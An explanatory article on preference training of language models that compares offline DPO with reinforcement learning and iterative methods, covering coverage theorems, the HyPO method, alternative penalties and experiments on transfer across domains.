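# One-step versus iterative alignment: training language models on a fixed preference dataset or on preferences collected in rounds

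## How preference training works, and what makes it one-step or iterative

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which the model learns from judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The judgments come from people or from other models standing in for them. Preference training is a method of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its users and developers intend. It is appealing because people can usually tell a good answer from a bad one even when they could not write down what makes it good. The simplest version, called one-step or offline alignment, trains the model once on a fixed collection of judgments. Iterative alignment works in rounds. In each round, the partly trained model writes new responses, a judge compares or scores them, and training resumes on the results.

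Preference training is older than chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by asking people to compare clips a second or two long, and continued to collect comparisons as the agents learned. When they instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, using a simulated judge, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies never ended. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, developed the idea into a three-stage method for training OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the last two stages into one, which made one-step training affordable for almost anyone. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement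 Learning from Human Feedback*, presents preference training alongside two other methods, imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

### From text predictor to policy

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. When Lambert prompts a large one, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gives the right name and then continues with executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar, as a scraped web page might.

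Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the format of a response. People write good responses to a range of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is a *policy*, meaning that it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A frozen copy of it usually serves as the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Later training measures how far the policy has moved from this copy.

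The next step is to collect preference pairs. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and a labeller says which is better. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at once, which is efficient because a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Their comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts. Any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the data reflects considerable disagreement between them. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (for "winning") and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "losing").

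### From comparisons to a score

To train on comparisons, most methods assume that a hidden number, the reward $r(x,y)$, measures how good each response is. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts a difference in reward into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

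Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A gives clear steps and has a reward of 2. Response B is vaguer and has a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. A difference of 2 would give 88 in 100, and equal rewards would give 50. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73, because only the difference counts, and DPO depends on this fact.

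The Bradley–Terry model is a simplification, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list ways it fails. People's preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Labellers also differ. A 73% win rate could mean that everybody leans slightly towards A, or that 73% of people firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. Pairwise data cannot distinguish these cases, and the model assigns the same reward gap to both.

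The classic recipe next trains a second network, the *explicit reward model*, to output $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the network to make the judgments in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the pairs. The reward model does not have to be the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

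### The objective and its solution

With a reward in hand, the obvious move is to train the policy to score as highly as possible. The standard objective adds a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. A larger coefficient β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The policy should stay near the kind of responses the reward model learned from, because the reward model is accurate only on those, and without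 the penalty the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. In the carpet example, suppose A and B are the only possible responses, and the reference policy gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. The best policy then gives A about 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 93% with β = 0.25. The rewards are the same in all three cases, but a smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

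Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every response the model could write. Developers therefore approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This loop repeats thousands of times. It works, but it requires keeping several large networks in memory and generating text throughout training, and PPO has a reputation for instability.

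### How DPO drops the reward model

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from the same exact solution and reads it backwards. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy also reveals the reward for which it would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward still contains a term in $Z(x)$, but that term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, so the term cancels.

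The carpet example confirms this. With β = 1, response A's probability rose from 20% to 40.5%, and the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one is 0.70. Response B's probability fell from 80% to 59.5%, so its logarithm is −0.30. The difference between the two logarithms is 1.0, which equals the reward gap we started with, and we didn't need $Z(x)$ to calculate it.

Rafailov and colleagues then put this expression into the reward model's own training loss, with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown best one. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is above 1 when the policy has made a response more probable than it was under the reference. The DPO loss is then

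$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \underset{\text{pairs in } \mathcal{D}}{\text{average of}}\; -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

For each pair in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the loss compares how much more probable the policy has made the preferred response, relative to the reference, with how much more probable it has made the rejected one. The loss is small when the first change clearly exceeds the second. When training starts from the reference policy, both logarithms are zero, so the policy implicitly gives each response in a pair a probability of one half of being preferred. Each update then pushes the policy towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

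The quantity $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the *implicit reward*. It comes from the policy's own probabilities instead of a separate network, and a developer can use it to rank new responses.

In theory, DPO and the reinforcement-learning recipe have the same optimal policy, but they learn from different text. The original objective averages over responses that the policy writes, while the DPO loss averages over $\mathcal{D}$ and can be computed without the policy writing anything. The two methods also constrain the policy differently. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the ideal solution and does not restrain the policy during training. How much this harms the result depends largely on coverage, meaning how well the responses in the dataset represent those that the trained policy might produce.

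The responses in a preference dataset can differ from those the policy would write even before training starts. In the standard DPO recipe, the reference policy writes both responses and people label them. But Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, expected most users to download a public preference dataset, whose responses may come from another model. They suggest that these users first fine-tune on the dataset's preferred responses, so that the reference policy at least resembles the source of the data. Researchers call responses *on-policy* if the current policy wrote them and *off-policy* otherwise. A downloaded dataset is often off-policy from the first step, and even one built from the policy's own responses becomes off-policy as the policy changes.

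### What each method refreshes

Whether preference training is one-step or iterative depends on which of four things the developer updates during training: the responses, the judgments on them, the prompts, and the reference policy.

| Method | Responses | Judgments | Prompts | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model | New at every step | Fixed; a reward model fitted to them scores the new responses | Usually a fixed pool, which can include unlabelled prompts | Usually fixed |
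| Iterative DPO | New each round | Often fixed, as in the row above; sometimes new | Often a fresh batch each round | Fixed, or reset to the last round's policy |
| Repeated collection of human judgments | New each round | New each round | Can be new each round | The developer's choice |

Ordinary DPO is purely one-step. The second row causes confusion because reinforcement learning produces fresh responses throughout training, so it looks like the opposite of training on a fixed dataset. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, class PPO as iterative at the level of single steps. But every score comes from a reward model, and if that model learned from one batch of comparisons, training has used no new human preferences since. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between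 online and offline alignment algorithms*, stress this about the methods they compare. Their "online" and "offline" versions use the same prompts and preference pairs, and differ only in where the training responses come from.

InstructGPT is closer to the second row than to the fourth. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which people compare outputs of the current best policy, and those comparisons are used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, they report, most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

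The word "online" therefore covers two remedies. One draws new responses and scores them with old judgments, while the other collects new judgments. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses "online learning" in the second sense, in which the policy improves through further interaction with people. New judgments can also come from a language model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a form of online DPO in which the current policy writes two responses and another language model immediately picks the better one.

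Iterative DPO can fall on either side of this line, depending on the version. In the version that Zhang and colleagues define, a preference model fitted once to the original pairs makes all the later judgments, and each round uses its own share of the prompts. Other versions get these judgments from people, an outside model, or the policy itself. Xiong and colleagues keep the starting model as the reference policy throughout, while some others replace it each round with the policy from the round before. Updating the reference in this way limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total.

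### Three kinds of new situation

A situation can be new to a model in at least three ways, which correspond to the response $y$, the prompt $x$, and the reward $r$ in the formulas above. Critics of one-step alignment often object that a model trained this way cannot cope with new situations, but this is too vague to test unless they specify which kind they mean.

In *response shift*, the prompts stay familiar but the policy starts to write responses unlike any in the data. Suppose the labellers compared short answers to household questions and tended to prefer the fuller one. The policy learns to write fuller answers, and soon it answers the carpet question with three pages on the chemistry of tannins. The dataset contains no comparisons involving answers that long. Training itself causes this kind of shift, so it can occur even if nothing outside the model changes. *SAIL* (2026) describes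 the same problem in image generators, where the model moves further from a fixed preference dataset as it changes.

*Task shift* occurs when users bring prompts unlike those in the data. For example, an assistant trained on preference pairs about recipes and emails might be asked about a clause in a tenancy agreement. A good answer may need caution and exact wording, which the recipe comparisons never rewarded. Preference training can still carry over to new tasks. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English and very little of it concerned code, but Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could summarise code and answer questions about it, and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Their probe was informal, so it does not show how reliably this happens.

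In *preference drift*, the prompt and responses stay the same, but which response people prefer changes. A labeller who prefers a chatty, emoji-filled reply in January may find it tiresome a year later. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) name new information, changes in who is being asked, and social influence as causes. Standard DPO assumes that preferences don't change over time. If a dataset spans several years, DPO treats drift as random error and gives the oldest judgments the same weight as the newest.

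The three changes can occur together, since an unfamiliar task usually draws out unfamiliar responses too, but they need different fixes. Sampling from the current policy addresses response shift by adding the policy's new responses to training, provided that the judge can score them sensibly. Task shift also requires new prompts and a judge who understands them. New responses alone don't correct preference drift, because a reward model fitted to the January judgments will keep scoring the emoji higher until someone collects new judgments.

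## Responses the fixed dataset never shows

A preference dataset holds only a handful of the possible responses to each prompt. DPO adjusts the probabilities of those few, and the probabilities of all the others change as a side effect. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses gradually fell over a DPO training run. Probabilities add up to one, so responses outside the pairs must have gained what the pairs lost. No labeller has looked at those other responses, which might be better than anything in the dataset or might be gibberish.

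In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) asked when a training method can guarantee a good result even though the dataset leaves out some responses. They concluded that DPO needs data covering nearly everything a policy could write, while reinforcement learning against a reward model needs much less coverage, even when the reward model was trained on the same pairs.

### Global and local coverage

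Coverage is measured by comparing a response's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the policy that produced the data. Song and colleagues take the simplest case, in which the reference policy wrote all the labelled responses. If the trained policy writes a response 20% of the time and the reference policy wrote it 1% of the time, the ratio is 20. Any error in the learned reward for that response then matters 20 times as much when the trained policy is used as it did in training.

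Global coverage puts a ceiling on this ratio for every policy at once:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{glo}} \qquad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

"Every policy" includes policies that always write the same response, however strange, so the reference must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$.

Local coverage keeps the inequality but applies it only to policies near the reference:

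$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{k} \qquad \text{for every } \pi \text{ with } \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le k$$

These policies form a "KL ball" of radius $k$ around the reference. Since the ball contains only some of the policies, $C_k$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be far smaller. Raheja and Pochhi describe the weaker condition as coverage of the best policy alone, but Song and colleagues require more than that. They conjecture that covering only the best policy would not be enough for ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

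Global coverage is an unrealistic requirement for a language model. The summaries in Song and colleagues' experiments run to 53 tokens. If the reference gives each token of some odd 53-token summary a probability of one in ten, the whole summary has a probability of $10^{-53}$, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{53}$. A guarantee multiplied by a number that large is too loose to be useful.

### What the theorems say

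Suppose that training has gone well in the ordinary sense: averaged over responses from the reference policy, the learned reward is close to the true one, with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$. The learned reward is DPO's implicit reward or the output of an explicit reward model, which Song and colleagues assume always lies between $-R$ and $R$. Write $J(\pi)$ for the standard objective, computed with the true reward. Up to constant factors, the trained policies then fall short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

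$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \lesssim C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) \lesssim C_{k}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \;\text{ with }\; k = \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

Both proofs use the same argument. A policy that is optimal for a slightly wrong reward falls short of the best policy by at most the reward's error on the responses that either policy produces. We know the error on the reference policy's responses, and the coverage constant lets us use it to bound the error on those other responses.

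The two methods need different constants because only reinforcement learning is sure to stay inside the ball. If the reward is bounded, so is the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ by which reinforcement learning multiplies each reference probability, and the KL divergence cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. DPO's loss involves only the responses in the dataset, so it does not directly constrain the probabilities of other responses.

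### A response that nobody labelled

Song and colleagues use an example with one prompt and three possible responses to prove that DPO needs global coverage. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and $y_3$ zero, and all three true rewards are 0, so the best policy is the reference itself.

Now suppose DPO's implicit reward is slightly off, at −0.1 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. The implicit reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so

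$$\pi(y_1) = \pi(y_2) = 0.5\, e^{-0.1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, $y_1$ and $y_2$ each have a probability of 45.2%, and $y_3$ has the remaining 9.5%. With β = 0.1, the same error results in probabilities of 18.4% each for $y_1$ and $y_2$ and 63.2% for $y_3$. The reward's mean squared error is 0.01 in both cases, which most people would call a good fit.

The KL divergence of this policy from the reference is infinite. When β = 1, the term for $y_3$ is $0.095 \times \log(0.095/0)$, which is infinite because the reference probability is zero. The objective $J$ is therefore minus infinity, however good $y_3$ is.

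More data of the same kind would not help, because the error is the same for $y_1$ and $y_2$ and cancels in the DPO loss. Labellers who see two equally good responses choose at random, and any policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probabilities fits their choices perfectly. For example, a policy that gives 1% to each and 98% to $y_3$ has the same expected loss as the reference.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in this example. Even if its reward model makes the same errors on $y_1$ and $y_2$ and overrates $y_3$ as much as the ceiling allows, the policy still gives $y_3$ zero probability, because it multiplies the reference probability of $y_3$, which is zero, by a finite number.

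Exact zeros make reinforcement learning look safer than it is, because a real language model gives every string of tokens some tiny probability. Suppose instead that the reference gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a million. The DPO policy for β = 1 can stay almost the same, but its KL divergence is now about 1, so the infinite divergence was partly due to the exact zero. For reinforcement learning, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the reward model gives $y_3$ a reward of 1. The policy then gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.0003% with β = 1, nearly 6% with β = 0.1, and over 99.9% with β = 0.05. A bounded reward protects the policy only while β is large enough relative to the bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make a single response exponentially more probable than the reference did. They have to assume that $C_k$,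 which is always finite, is also reasonably small.

The theorem also shows only that DPO cannot rule this policy out, not that DPO will produce it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever output the policy in the counterexample. Song and colleagues partly answer this with their result for IPO (identity preference optimization), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, where the disastrous policy exactly minimises the expected loss. But many policies share that minimum, and which of them training reaches depends on where it starts and on how the network links the probabilities of different responses.

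### When DPO finds the better answer

In the three-response example, the policy learns nothing about $y_3$ from learning about $y_1$. In a language model, the same weights produce every response, so learning about one response can affect others. Song and colleagues show with a second example that these shared weights can keep DPO from failing.

Suppose that answers to the question about red wine on a carpet differ only in their shares of small talk and instructions. Response $y_1$ is all small talk, $y_2$ is half and half, and $y_3$ is all instructions. The true reward is 1 for pure small talk and 10 for pure instructions, so the mixed answer earns 5.5. (Song and colleagues print these two weights in the opposite order, which would make $y_1$ the best response, but their result holds only with the order used here.) The reference gives each response a probability of one third, and the dataset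 compares only $y_1$ with $y_2$.

The policy in this example has one weight for small talk and one for instructions, and a response's probability depends on its mix of the two. Labellers prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ about 98.9% of the time, since $\sigma(4.5) \approx 0.989$. With β = 1, DPO can match that rate only by raising the weight on instructions by 9 relative to the weight on small talk. The same change puts $y_3$ as far above $y_2$ in log-probability as $y_2$ is above $y_1$. The probability of $y_3$ rises from 33% to 98.9%, while $y_2$ falls to about 1.1% and $y_1$ to almost nothing. DPO has correctly lowered the probabilities of both responses it trained on.

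*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) states that if high-reward responses are missing from the pairs, the DPO objective does not explicitly raise their probability. This is true of each response taken alone, but in the carpet example, training on the labelled responses indirectly raises the missing response's probability because both depend on the same weights.

Those weights would have generalized a misleading trend just as readily. Suppose people find pure instructions curt and the true reward of $y_3$ is −5. The dataset would be the same, because it never compares $y_3$ with anything, and DPO would still give $y_3$ a probability of 98.9%. Extrapolation works when the true reward continues the trend in the data. The three pages on tannins have the same cause, since people preferred fuller answers only up to a point and training extrapolated that preference beyond it.

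Song and colleagues tested both situations in small simulations. In one, 100 responses shared 16 features, and the 10,000 preference pairs involved only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the best response's probability while the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely. In the other, 500 responses shared no features, and the pairs covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although their true rewards were random numbers between −10 and 10. Song and colleagues add in the published version that extrapolation isn't guaranteed even with shared features, since the policy may settle on a labelled response that closely resembles the best one. This failure is mild because such a response is nearly as good.

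Sharing can also do harm when coverage is perfect. Gopalan and colleagues construct a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$, which gives three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and the reference gives each response a probability of one third. Almost all the comparisons in the dataset are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. In the limiting case where the dataset contains only those comparisons and β is 1, the best response's probability drops from 33% to 9% and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85, even with unlimited data.

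The example doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, but it shows how much the theorem depends on assuming that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses. That assumption fails here because no setting of $\theta$ can represent these rewards.

### HyPO: restraint without new labels

The comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning is somewhat uneven, because only reinforcement learning has a bounded reward. Song and colleagues justify this by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. They also prove that if DPO could discard every policy with a KL divergence above $2R/\beta$, it would get the same guarantee as reinforcement learning. On this account, DPO lacks a check on responses outside the dataset, and adding one doesn't require a separate reward model.

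Their method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds that check. At each step, it computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. The current policy then generates new responses to prompts from the dataset, and HyPO uses them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference. The update improves the fit to the pairs and lowers the KL divergence. HyPO uses no preference labels or reward model scores for the new responses.

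Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using two sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models. GPT-4 judged the summaries on 600 examples, and the figures are averages over three training runs. Each method's win rate was measured separately, so the two rates don't show how often one method's summaries would beat the other's.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
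|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The six-point gain for the larger model is about three times the standard deviation between HyPO runs. The gain for the smaller model is less than twice that spread, which is weak evidence from three runs.

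A KL of 69 means that a typical summary from the DPO policy is about $10^{30}$ times as probable under that policy as under the reference. Over 53 tokens, that is a factor of less than four per token, so many small changes have compounded. HyPO reduces the total factor to about $10^{21}$, which is a large improvement but still leaves the policy far from the reference.

They also trained the larger model for five passes through the data instead of one. As training went on, HyPO kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO did. They measured only the KL divergence, on 300 validation examples, so the test doesn't show that the summaries were better.

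They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where a model judges responses to instructions, the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it almost unchanged at 8.09. But in this experiment HyPO also penalized long responses, so the KL term may not explain all of its advantage over DPO.

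HyPO needs no more networks in memory than DPO, but it takes longer to train because it has to generate responses. The summarisation runs took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO, and the chat run took 18 hours, compared with three. HyPO's win rate on summaries was also below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues take this to mean that coverage doesn't explain everything, and suggest that an explicit reward model may generalise better. Tang and colleagues also found in their experiments that coverage alone could not account for the gap between online and offline training.

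### What theory has added since 2024

Later results indicate that much of offline training's weakness comes from DPO's particular penalty, although the title of Song and colleagues' paper suggests that the weakness is inherent. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) keep the dataset fixed and change one line of the loss. They replace DPO's $\beta \log \rho$ with $\beta(\rho + \log \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. The extra term penalizes large departures from the reference much more heavily. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Under the new penalty, the limit is around 11.

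A policy trained with the new penalty is guaranteed to do about as well as any other policy that the data cover well, even if the data don't cover the rest of the policy space. The guarantee requires that the network can represent the best policy under that penalty and that the implicit rewards are bounded.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, show that even the ordinary KL penalty can suffice if the learner is pessimistic, meaning that it subtracts a margin from its reward estimates that is larger where the data are thinner. An unfamiliar response therefore needs a very high estimated reward before the policy favours it. The data then need to cover only the best policy, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that some dependence on that coverage is unavoidable. The margin can only be roughly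 approximated for a large neural network, so this method is further from everyday use than a one-line change to DPO.

Neither method can supply information that the dataset lacks. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, calculate what new judgments add. In their model, any offline method needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case to bring the policy's parameters within $\epsilon$ of the best ones, where $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target. If the policy writes new responses each round and a judge compares them, each round's data cover the target better than the last. The term that depends on coverage then falls to about $C \log(1/\epsilon)$, although a separate $1/\epsilon^2$ term that doesn't depend on $C$ remains.

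Suppose $C$ is 1,000 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Leaving out the constants, which can be large, the offline method needs about 100,000 comparisons and the iterative one a few thousand. Both need roughly $C$ comparisons before they learn anything useful, so using rounds doesn't fix a policy that almost never writes a good response. The analysis also assumes a judge who always reflects the true preferences, and policies as simple as the one in the carpet example. Kim and colleagues also show that two rounds are enough, instead of many, if half of each batch comes from a precomputed mix of informative prompts and responses.

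### The same prompts throughout

All these guarantees concern new responses to prompts from the training distribution. Song and colleagues define the ceiling on the probability ratio only for prompts that can occur in that distribution, and they define the reward error as an average over it. Kim and colleagues likewise draw the prompts for every round from one fixed source.

A reward model can therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem on household questions and still give the wrong score to an answer about a tenancy agreement. Reinforcement learning on household prompts would not reveal the error, however many responses the policy generated, and HyPO's KL check would not either. A small KL divergence on household prompts also does not limit how far the policy has moved on other prompts, because the changed weights affect its answers to every prompt.

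## Carrying a fixed preference dataset to new tasks and subject areas

When the prompts change, a trained model has to extrapolate from what people liked about the old answers, and the old comparisons often fit several explanations. Suppose that in a dataset of household questions, the better answer always has clearer steps and is also more correct. A reward model gives weight $w_1$ to clear steps and $w_2$ to correctness. If the two answers differ by one unit on each feature and labellers pick the better one 88% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires

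$$\sigma(w_1 + w_2) = 0.88, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_1 + w_2 \approx 2$$

The data determine only the sum of the weights, so weights of 2 and 0 fit as well as 1 and 1 or 0 and 2.

Suppose a tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit. Answer A gives five clear steps based on a misreading of the lease. Answer B correctly explains that the answer depends on one clause, but gives no steps. A scores one unit higher on clarity and one unit lower on correctness, so its predicted win rate is $\sigma(w_1 - w_2)$. That is 88% for the first pair of weights, 50% for the second and 12% for the third. DPO has the same problem because its implicit reward is learned from the same comparisons.

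New answers to the household questions would help only if someone made new judgments of them. A person's judgment of a clear but wrong answer about carpets would help separate the weight given to clarity from the weight given to correctness, whereas a frozen reward model would apply the weights it already has. Even new judgments of answers about carpets can't show how much caution people want in legal advice.

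The prospects for transfer are better than this suggests, because pretraining exposes a language model to a lot of text about leases, and about what good advice looks like, before it is trained on any preference pairs. How far a fixed dataset carries over is therefore an empirical question.

### Three changes of subject

Earlier studies of this question mostly tested one training method at a time. Kirk and colleagues, for instance, analysed reinforcement learning with PPO in *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity*. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared plain supervised fine-tuning with five preference methods: DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and scores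 each against the group's average. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single responses marked good or bad. ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimization) trains the model to imitate the preferred response and adds a preference term, without using a reference policy.

They applied these methods to two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, in three transfers. Each transfer has a source domain with human preferences and a target domain with prompts and ordinary responses but no usable preferences. The first goes from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The second goes from questions on the Reddit forum AskEngineers to those on AskCulinary. The third goes from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm within the same safety dataset.

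For summaries and forum questions, the score is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the language model GPT-5-nano judged the trained model's response better than a human-written one. For safety, the score is the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. The *generalization gap* is the source score minus the target score. A model that wins 85% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 38% on news articles has a gap of 47 points.

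Karouzos and colleagues also checked the judge against human annotators on the forum questions. The judge agreed with individual annotators 62–80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69–77% of the time, so the judge was about as good as another annotator. However, the check covered only 60 items per forum.

### A small gap can mean two things

The table shows win rates on summaries when all the fine-tuning and preference data came from Reddit. DPO, PPO and GRPO each started from a supervised model like the one in the second row.

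| Training on Reddit data | Llama: Reddit | Llama: news | Llama: gap | OLMo: Reddit | OLMo: news | OLMo: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | 41.8% | 39.1% | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% | 46.9 | 41.1% | 40.1% | 1.0 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 48.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 |

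Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO raised Llama's win rate by 26 points on Reddit posts but by only two points on news. Karouzos and colleagues think the most likely reason for gaps like this is that the model overfitted to cues that correlate with quality on Reddit, as the model that put all its weight on clear steps did.

The gap can be a misleading measure of transfer, though, because it also depends on the model's scores before training. Llama had a gap of 29 points before any fine-tuning, simply because it was much worse at news summaries. OLMo's gap after DPO is only one point, but DPO had hardly changed either score. On the safety test, GRPO training on cybercrime preferences raised OLMo's score on cybercrime requests from 35.9% to 46.3%, while its score on violent requests slipped from 48.2% to about 46.6%. The gap shrank from −12.3 points to −0.3, even though the model was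 no safer in the target domain than before.

Fresh sampling may sometimes keep a model from specialising too heavily in its training prompts, which preserves abilities it already had, but it doesn't add any information about the new task. This may explain why Llama's results seem to contradict the claim that fresh responses don't help with task shift. PPO and GRPO generated new summaries of Reddit posts throughout training, and both beat DPO on news by more than 20 points. But DPO reached 58.1% on news, level with both, when it was applied directly to the pretrained Llama without supervised fine-tuning on Reddit first. On OLMo the three methods finished within three points of each other.

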